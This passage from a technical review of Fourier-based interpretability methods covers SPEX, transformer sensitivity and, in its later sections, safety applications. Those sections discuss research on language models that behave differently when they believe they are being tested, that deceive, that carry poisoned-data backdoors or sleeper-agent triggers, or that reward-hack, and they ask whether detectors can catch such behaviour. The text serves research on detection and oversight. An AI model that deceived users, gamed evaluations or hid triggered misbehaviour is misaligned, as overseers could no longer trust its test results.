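AND is non-zero only in the last row, so each of its coefficients is the parity's value in that row divided by four. For XOR, we add the two middle rows and divide by four, and the single-switch parities cancel. This gives

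AND = ¼ − ¼χ₁ − ¼χ₂ + ¼χ₁₂

XOR = ½ − ½χ₁₂

The difference between AND and parity grows quickly with more inputs. The factor (1 − χᵢ)/2 is 1 if switch i is on and 0 if it is off, so the AND of k switches is the product of k such factors. Multiplying them out gives 2ᵏ coefficients, each of size 2⁻ᵏ. For ten switches, that is 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each. The parity of ten switches needs only one coefficient, plus a constant if the outputs are 0 and 1. A Fourier search therefore works well for parities but badly for ANDs of many inputs, which makes it a poor way to find behaviour that depends on a rare combination of conditions.

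If an analyst used ANDs as the building blocks instead, a parity of k switches would need 2ᵏ − 1 of them. So whether a function is sparse depends on the building blocks, just as the sparsity of a DFT depends on the order of the list.

### Finding the large coefficients

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used the transform to explain language models' outputs. Its example is the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the positive meaning comes from the combination. Existing methods for finding combinations check every group of words up to a chosen size, and a 1,000-word text contains about eight trillion groups of five words.

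SPEX avoids this search by choosing its masks, the patterns of kept and blanked words, so that it can identify the large coefficients directly. It relies on two properties of the transform.

If every mask in a batch keeps or removes words 1 and 2 together, the parities of {1, 3} and {2, 3} are identical on that batch, so the batch's Fourier transform gives only the sum of their coefficients. In the main experiments, SPEX uses random batches of 256 masks, and the transform of each batch groups all the coefficients into 256 such sums. If only a few coefficients are large, most of the sums contain at most one large coefficient.

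The other property identifies which coefficient that is. If we flip word 1 in every mask, swapping kept and removed, every parity that includes word 1 changes sign. A sum dominated by one coefficient therefore changes sign only if word 1 belongs to that coefficient's subset. Flipping each of 1,000 words in turn would work but be slow. Flipping well-chosen sets of words identifies a single word in ten steps, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a group of up to five words in about 50. SPEX chooses the sets using an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy channels, so it can tolerate some wrong signs. Once it finds a coefficient, it subtracts it from the other sums, which can reveal more coefficients.

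With three random batches and 50 flips of each, explaining one output for a text of 467 to 973 words takes 3 × 51 × 256 = 39,168 queries. This is a tiny fraction of the possible masks, but it is a lot of queries for one output.

The method assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these have low degree. If many are large, several fall into the same sum and their signs conflict. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail then. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) offers some independent support for the assumption, as it reports that most interactions it measured in language models were close to zero.

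### How well the coefficients predict the output

Kang and colleagues tested the recovered coefficients on 10,000 new random masks per text. Each score below is the share of the variance in the model's output that a method predicted. LIME gives each input a separate weight, while second-order Faith-Banzhaf also gives one to every pair.

| Task | Inputs | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
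| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | Too slow |
| Questions on several articles | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Questions on several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | Too slow |
| Questions needing counting or sums | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | Too slow |

SPEX consistently beats scoring each input separately, so combinations of inputs matter. Its advantage over scoring pairs is usually small. On the questions about several articles, the advantage is large for 8 to 15 sentences (0.87 against 0.63), but by 32 to 63 sentences SPEX does slightly worse. Its main benefit is that it still works on texts too long for the other methods. For the longest reviews, it used an average of 82 coefficients, far fewer than the number of words.

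A random mask removes about half the words, so these scores measure how well the coefficients predict the model's response to badly damaged text, and are weaker evidence about its response to ordinary edits. Kang and colleagues tested a more natural edit in one case study. They gave models a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. The coefficients suggested that a final sentence, about the strain of pulling the lever without stretching first, was pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Consistent with this, deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent, although the model still usually failed.

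### Using smaller groups to find larger ones

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries about tenfold for the same accuracy. They had noticed that when the coefficient for a group of words is large, the coefficients for the same group with one word left out are usually large too. In 20 film reviews and 20 image-captioning examples, this held for more than 80 per cent of the smaller groups.

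ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and fits decision trees to the results, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree tests one input at a time, so it can build up a large group from smaller ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without querying the model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the trees' accuracy. For 100 inputs, the experiments used about 1,300 to 5,300 masks.

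An AND produces this kind of family because every subset of its inputs has a coefficient of the same size, but a parity does not. In XOR, for example, neither input alone helps predict the output, so a tree has no useful first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse when the only large coefficients belong to unrelated groups of five inputs. SPEX does not need the smaller groups, so it is the safer choice if an analyst suspects a parity.

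Both methods find which inputs act together on one prompt, but neither finds the model's internal steps. For "never fails", the coefficients cannot show whether an early layer recognises the phrase or a later layer cancels two negative signals. Either mechanism could give the same output for every mask, and so the same coefficients. Butler and colleagues therefore describe their method as a precursor to mechanistic work.

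### Switches inside the network

The same method can be applied to a model's internal components instead of words, which brings it closer to the mechanism. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B as on-or-off inputs and measured accuracy on 120 history questions with 5,000 random combinations of heads turned off. They then used the Fourier coefficients to choose which heads to remove. The resulting models were more accurate on new questions than models chosen by scoring each head separately. Interactions accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. These results show which heads depend on one another for this task, but not what the heads compute.

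*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) looks for groups of neurons that jointly represent something. It treats each neuron as on or off and searches with a version of the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. The algorithm divides the subsets of neurons by whether they contain a given neuron, estimates the total power in each part from samples, discards any part with too little, and moves on to the next neuron.

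An analyst can choose which masks to test, but not which activation patterns occur. Most patterns never occur on real data, and Reing and colleagues set the output to zero for those, which creates misleading coefficients. In one of their examples, only four of the 32 patterns of five neurons occur. Neurons 3 and 4 always match the output, as does the parity of neurons 1 and 2, while neuron 5 is always on. Eight subsets then have the same coefficient, including the set of all five neurons, although one neuron is enough to predict the output. Activation Spectroscopy therefore rejects a neuron if the ones already chosen make it redundant. This gives a simpler description, but the data cannot show whether the network uses neuron 3 or neuron 4.

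They also tested the groups by intervening on neurons in a RoBERTa model that classifies the emotion in a sentence. Changing the neurons in at least one group altered the model's decision for 32.4 per cent of 6,400 sentences. A comparison with random groups of the same size would make this figure easier to interpret. Changing a whole group had a different effect from changing its neurons individually in only 0.96 per cent of cases, so there is little evidence that the neurons work as groups.

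### Why transformers favour low degree

Theory gives some reason to expect low-degree coefficients in transformers. The argument uses average sensitivity, which is the number of inputs that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all input settings. For a function with outputs of 1 and −1, this equals the sum of each squared coefficient multiplied by its degree. For example, the majority vote of three switches has three coefficients of degree 1 and one of degree 3, all of size ½, so its average sensitivity is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Counting directly gives the same number, because no single flip changes the result in the two unanimous settings and either of two flips changes it in the other six, for an average of (2 × 0 + 6 × 2) / 8 = 1.5.

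With n inputs, parity has a sensitivity of n, the maximum, while majority's grows only as √n. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function is fragile to small changes in its weights. Attention averages over the whole input, so flipping one bit changes its output by only about 1/n. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard spread, can magnify this small difference, but it also magnifies small errors in the weights. On long enough inputs, a tiny random change to the weights of a wide transformer computing parity raises its squared error to about that of always answering 0. The theorem does not imply this fragility for majority.

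The result concerns very long inputs and transformers that attend both forwards and backwards, but experiments with 4 to 30 bits showed the same pattern. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the truth table for random functions of ten bits. When the models filled in the rest, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones.

The difficulty lies mainly in training. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity on long inputs, but constructs a four-layer one that can. Yet *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that small transformers failed to fit even their training data on parity. Low degree does not guarantee that a function is easy, either. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues,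 2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, random weights almost never compute even "copy the first bit", which has degree 1. Transformers still learn this function well at ordinary lengths.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied how the preference for low degree affects learning when some combinations are missing from the training data. They trained a transformer on the product x₀x₁, where each input is 1 or −1, but left out every case in which both were −1. On the remaining cases, x₀x₁ equals x₀ + x₁ − 1, which has a lower degree. The transformer learned something very close to this formula, which gives −3 on the missing cases instead of 1. The preference was weaker in some transformers whose attention was limited to the current and earlier positions, as in most language models, particularly when the transformers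 had no explicit information about position.

This preference helps sparse-transform methods by making their assumptions more likely to hold. It can also hide a mistake when the analyst's masks leave out the same combination as the training data. A low-degree explanation will then fit every query and still be wrong about that combination.

There is much less reason to expect low degree when a model reasons in steps. The parity of a long list depends on every bit at once, but a model can compute it by writing down a running parity, where each step depends on only two bits. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers trained this way were not fragile even with around 300 bits. SPEX's language-model experiments scored short, direct answers, so they provide little evidence about models that reason at length first.

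Networks can also learn some parities without intermediate steps. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) trained several kinds of network on the parity of up to four inputs hidden among as many as 30. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the number of inputs, with a higher power when the parity involved more of them. The task is hard because a nearly correct guess gives no useful feedback. If the answer is the parity of inputs 1, 2 and 3, the parity of 1, 2 and 4 is right exactly half the time. The gradients still differ slightly for the relevant inputs, and training amplifies this difference long before the error falls. SPEX could find a low-degree parity like this as a single large coefficient, but ProxySPEX's trees could easily miss it.

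## What frequency analysis can show about safety-relevant behaviour

Much of the interest in reverse-engineering neural networks comes from AI safety. Researchers want to know whether a model will deceive its users, follow an instruction planted in its training data, or behave well only while being tested. None of these behaviours is obviously periodic, so it is unclear how much the Fourier methods that work on modular addition can help.

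### The conditions behind the successes

Modular addition suits Fourier analysis for at least five reasons:

| Condition | How modular addition meets it |
|---|---|
| Researchers can list every input | For p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs |
| The inputs have a known symmetry | Adding 1 moves every number one place around the circle |
| The outputs respect the symmetry | Adding 1 to a always moves the right answer by one place |
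| Few frequencies are active | Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses five of 56 |
| Researchers know the right answer | Anyone can calculate a + b modulo 113 |

A harder case is evaluation awareness, in which a model acts differently when it believes someone is testing it. If a model does this, a good result on a safety test is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of evaluation awareness in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in the model's internal state at each layer to get a direction for that layer. They then tested whether positions along each direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.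 At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random pair, one example of each kind, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.) At several other layers, the AUROC was below 0.5.

The question fails the first condition because nobody can list every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token prompts, so researchers have to sample.

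The only obvious symmetry is a swap between "real user" and "evaluator". The Fourier transform of two numbers consists of their sum and their difference. Apart from scale, the direction that Heidari and colleagues calculated is therefore already a Fourier component, averaged over 16 pairs. Calling it that adds nothing to the ordinary description, a difference between two averages.

The outputs do not follow the swap in any regular way. Heidari and colleagues had another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9 per cent of every model's answers scored 0. The correlation between these ratings and the internal signal stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for most models random directions correlated with the ratings about as strongly. Pushing the internal state towards the "evaluator" side raised the ratings by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending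 on the model, so the direction can influence what a model writes even though it does not predict which answers will mention a test.

It is also unclear whether a few features carry the information. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied deception, a related behaviour. They repeatedly found a direction that indicated deception, removed that direction and searched again. They found 20 directions in one 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. The models may not use all of these, but that is many more than a handful of key frequencies.

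Researchers know which dataset a prompt came from, but not whether the model treats the prompt as a test. Real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, which could explain part of the separation. The ratings cover only what models write about being tested, so they can't show whether a model is more honest during tests without mentioning them.

Fourier analysis becomes more useful if researchers build the set of inputs themselves. They could choose eight cues that might suggest a test, such as a multiple-choice format or an obviously invented company name, and write 256 versions of one request, one for each combination of cues. The Boolean Fourier transform of the results would then show which cues and combinations change the model's behaviour. With 20 answers per version, the standard error of each coefficient is at most 0.007. A cue that changes the rate of some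 behaviour by five percentage points has a coefficient of 0.025, so it would be detectable. The experiment would cover only the cues that the researchers thought of, and it would not explain how the model processes them.

### The cost of finding a rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves only when 20 independent conditions all hold, and a random prompt meets each of them half the time. The behaviour then appears about once in a million (2²⁰) queries. An auditor who sends 100,000 random queries has a 91 per cent chance of missing the behaviour, and would need to send about 3.1 million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

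A Boolean Fourier transform does not make this search easier. The behaviour is an AND of 20 inputs, so its power is spread evenly over about a million coefficients, each roughly one millionth in size. Any thousand of them would hold only 0.1 per cent of the power.

If the behaviour never appears in the auditor's sample, every estimated coefficient is zero, exactly as it would be for a harmless model. Noise makes the problem much worse. If the measured output varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the auditor needs about 11 billion queries before the standard error falls to the size of one coefficient. A single case of the behaviour would stand out from that noise, so watching for unusual outputs takes far fewer queries than estimating the spectrum.

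Once the auditor has found one case of the behaviour, its conditions are easy to work out. If 1,000 inputs could matter and 20 do, the auditor can identify the 20 with 1,000 queries, by changing each input in turn and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Nearly all the queries go into finding the first case, and good guesses sharply reduce that number. An auditor who correctly guesses ten of the 20 conditions needs only about 1,000 queries on average to find a case.

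In practice, conditions are rarely independent. Cues that suggest a test tend to occur together, so a model that reacts to them may do so much more often than once in a million queries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, also describes a statistical method for forecasting harmful behaviour from a small sample of queries. The highest probabilities of such behaviour grow predictably with the number of queries, so researchers can extrapolate to samples up to a thousand times larger. However, there may be no trend to extrapolate if a trigger has no effect until all 20 conditions hold.

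Theoretical work cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours can evade every efficient test. Behaviours that are less carefully hidden may still leave traces inside the model. Barez and colleagues point to "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Standard tests missed the behaviour, but a detector that read the models' internal states found it.

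### Detecting poisoned training data

Many recent detectors have "spectral" in their names or descriptions, but the word often refers to eigenvalues or singular values, not frequencies.

Spectral signatures is a defence against poisoned training data, in which an attacker has added examples that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records its internal state for each example and finds the direction along which these states vary most (the top singular vector). Poisoned examples often lie far out along this direction, so the defender removes the most extreme examples and retrains.

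*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 settings of the spectral signature defence against nine attacks on a model that summarises computer code. With no defence, every attack worked every time, even when only 1 per cent of the data was poisoned. For six of the nine attacks, the usual settings were not the best. One attack still succeeded 100 per cent of the time with the usual settings, but only 4.29 per cent of the time with better ones. However, no single setting was best for every attack, and a real defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so the defence may not usually do that well.

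The defence also works only if poisoned examples look unusual. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested it on attacks with no trigger, which replace secure code with insecure code that does the same job and leave the written description unchanged. Spectral signatures failed to separate the poisoned examples in any of three small code models. Two other kinds of detector also struggled.

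Spectral signatures require data to check, which is sometimes unavailable. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples, or that an auditor may have only the finished model. Even when spectral signatures work, they pick out suspicious examples without showing what the model learned from them.

### Detecting hallucinations

Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents HSAD, a detector that applies a discrete Fourier transform (DFT) to a model's internal state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and HSAD records four vectors from each, so each of the 4,096 coordinates of the internal state gives a list of 128 values. HSAD takes the DFT of each list, keeps the height of the tallest peak and passes the 4,096 heights to a trained classifier. Across four question-answering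 datasets and two models, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.95.

These peaks may come from how the list is ordered rather than from any oscillation in the model's processing. Within each layer, the four vectors alternate between the model's running state and an update to it. Updates are usually smaller, so the list probably swings between large and small values whatever the model is doing, which creates a peak at period 2. The classifier also receives only the height of each peak, not its frequency. HSAD did better with the DFT than with the largest value in each list, so the peaks contain some extra information, but we can't tell from that comparison what it is.

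*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses eigenvalues instead. Its method, LapEigvals, treats attention weights as links between tokens in a graph and calculates the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, a matrix that describes those links. Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the matrix has only zeros on one side of its diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. Each one is the average attention a token receives minus its attention to itself. A simple classifier trained on the largest eigenvalues had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.89 across six datasets and three models. It performed worse when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

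The two methods did about equally well on the datasets they share, using Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | HSAD (frequencies) | LapEigvals (eigenvalues) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| NQ Open | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The studies used different rules for deciding which answers were hallucinations, so the small differences between their results mean little. But nothing here suggests that frequencies are especially informative.

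In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) later gave a simpler description of the eigenvalues. The first part of each eigenvalue measures how strongly a token acts as an attention sink, meaning that it attracts a disproportionate share of attention. Using this measure directly gave better results in most of their tests, though they caution that the link with hallucination may not be causal.

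*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) combines the two senses of "spectral" to detect errors when models use software tools. It writes the model's internal states as a sum of eigenvectors of the attention graph's Laplacian, and counts a component as high-frequency if it changes sharply between tokens that attend to each other. If the tokens formed a ring with equal links between neighbours, this would be the ordinary DFT. But attention links change with every prompt, so a component in one prompt has no fixed counterpart in another, and it is hard to treat components as lasting features of the model in the way that key frequencies are.

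*Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) comes closer to explaining an error, because it filters high frequencies out of the internal states of a model that answers questions about images and measures the effect. It concludes that low frequencies support the model's basic reliability, while high frequencies limit how well it can do. Filtering shows that these frequencies matter, but not what the model computes with them.

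### Detecting deception

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports perfect lie detection using a measure called residual rank. This is the share of the sum of the singular values of a model's internal states that comes from all but the eight largest. It is higher when the states vary in many directions.

Nyoma trained one GPT-2 model to answer correctly except after a trigger word, and another to always answer wrongly. On the same wrong answers, the first model had a residual rank of 0.165 and the second 0.077. Nyoma argues that the extra variation comes from a conflict with the correct answers the first model had learned. Three larger models told to lie in a role-play also had higher residual rank on every fact tested (18, 40 and 34 facts). The same was true of two models that made up their own lies to win a bluffing game, on 24 and 11 facts.

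These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompts for lies and honest answers also differed. In the GPT-2 comparison, only the first model's prompts contained the trigger. Length also strongly affects residual rank, which is always zero for a text of eight tokens or fewer. Nyoma repeated one role-play test with honest prompts padded to the same length, and the lies still scored higher on all 20 facts. But the padding was one repeated word, which adds little variety. A better control would use the bluffing prompt in cases where the model told the truth anyway. One of the models lied about only 11 of 35 facts, so some of the other 24 might provide such cases.

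A separate test found a direction in the model's state that distinguished lies from honest answers, but shifting the state along it did not control lying. Adding the direction when the model was answering honestly produced incoherent text, and subtracting it when the model was lying never produced a truthful answer in eight attempts. The direction may therefore indicate a lie, or a prompt to lie, without being part of how the model lies.

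Ordinary linear probes can detect deception without a spectral method. Boxo and colleagues' probes were 70 to 80 per cent accurate on models with more than 7 billion parameters and over 90 per cent accurate on versions trained to reason, but no better than chance on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Even a good detector can be impractical when deception is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 90 per cent of deceptive answers but also flags 10 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and 9,990 honest ones. If the scores for both kinds of answer follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.96, slightly higher than the best hallucination result above.

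### Early warning of new abilities

The best safety argument for the work on modular addition is that it might help researchers anticipate sudden changes in a model's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues cite a case in which making a model just 30 per cent larger led to reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how its designers measure success. If the mechanism for such behaviour forms gradually, researchers might detect it before the behaviour appears, as they can with grokking by tracking restricted and excluded loss.

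There is some evidence of similar warning signs in language models. Barez and colleagues describe a model whose attention began to follow sentence structure before the model improved on a grammar test. In another case, a model's fact-recall components formed while its performance was flat, shortly before it improved.

However, as Barez and colleagues stress, nearly all this evidence is retrospective, because it starts from the finished mechanism. For an ability that no model has yet, there is no finished mechanism to study. One way around this is to study a smaller model that already has the ability and look for the same mechanism in a larger one. The measure used to detect the mechanism would have to be general, though, because even key frequencies differ between training runs.

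Barez and colleagues also note that grokking experiments differ from language-model pretraining in amount of data, weight decay and number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the experiments' quantitative results transfer to pretraining. A sudden jump in performance may come from gradual changes in many parts of a model, in which case there may be no single mechanism to watch. Researchers have made some forecasts without studying mechanisms. They fine-tuned small models on a task, measured how much earlier the ability appeared, and used this to predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

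Nanda and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits in 2023. Their analysis took a lot of manual work, and their measures apply only to small networks on one task. They expected larger models to use more and larger circuits, and called for automated analysis and for measures that do not depend on the task.

### Toy models and new symmetries

Small networks can also expose weaknesses in general tools. Barez and colleagues suggest using toy models with known mechanisms as benchmarks for interpretability methods. Work on modular arithmetic has already exposed one such weakness, since a network with no attention can get a Clock-like score on distance irrelevance. A tool that fails on a network whose mechanism is known should not be trusted on a frontier model, though passing does not show that the tool will work at that scale.

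The work on permutations also gives researchers reason not to be overconfident. Barez and colleagues point out that three successive explanations of the same kind of network each revised the one before, even though the networks were tiny and researchers could check every input. If researchers search 30 per cent of a large model's computation and find no circuit for deception, there could still be one in the other 70 per cent. Barez and colleagues add that capable models might learn to represent information in ways that resist whatever tools researchers use.

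Fourier methods could still become more widely useful if researchers find symmetries in other tasks. Chen and colleagues treated each class of numbers modulo 165 separately and showed that these methods can work even when no single transform suits the whole task. But a model may not use a task's symmetry. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds months by ordinary addition instead of moving around a circle of 12. Chen and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing from algebra how to sort the numbers before they looked inside the network. Nobody yet knows a comparable way to sort prompts for studying deception or evaluation awareness.
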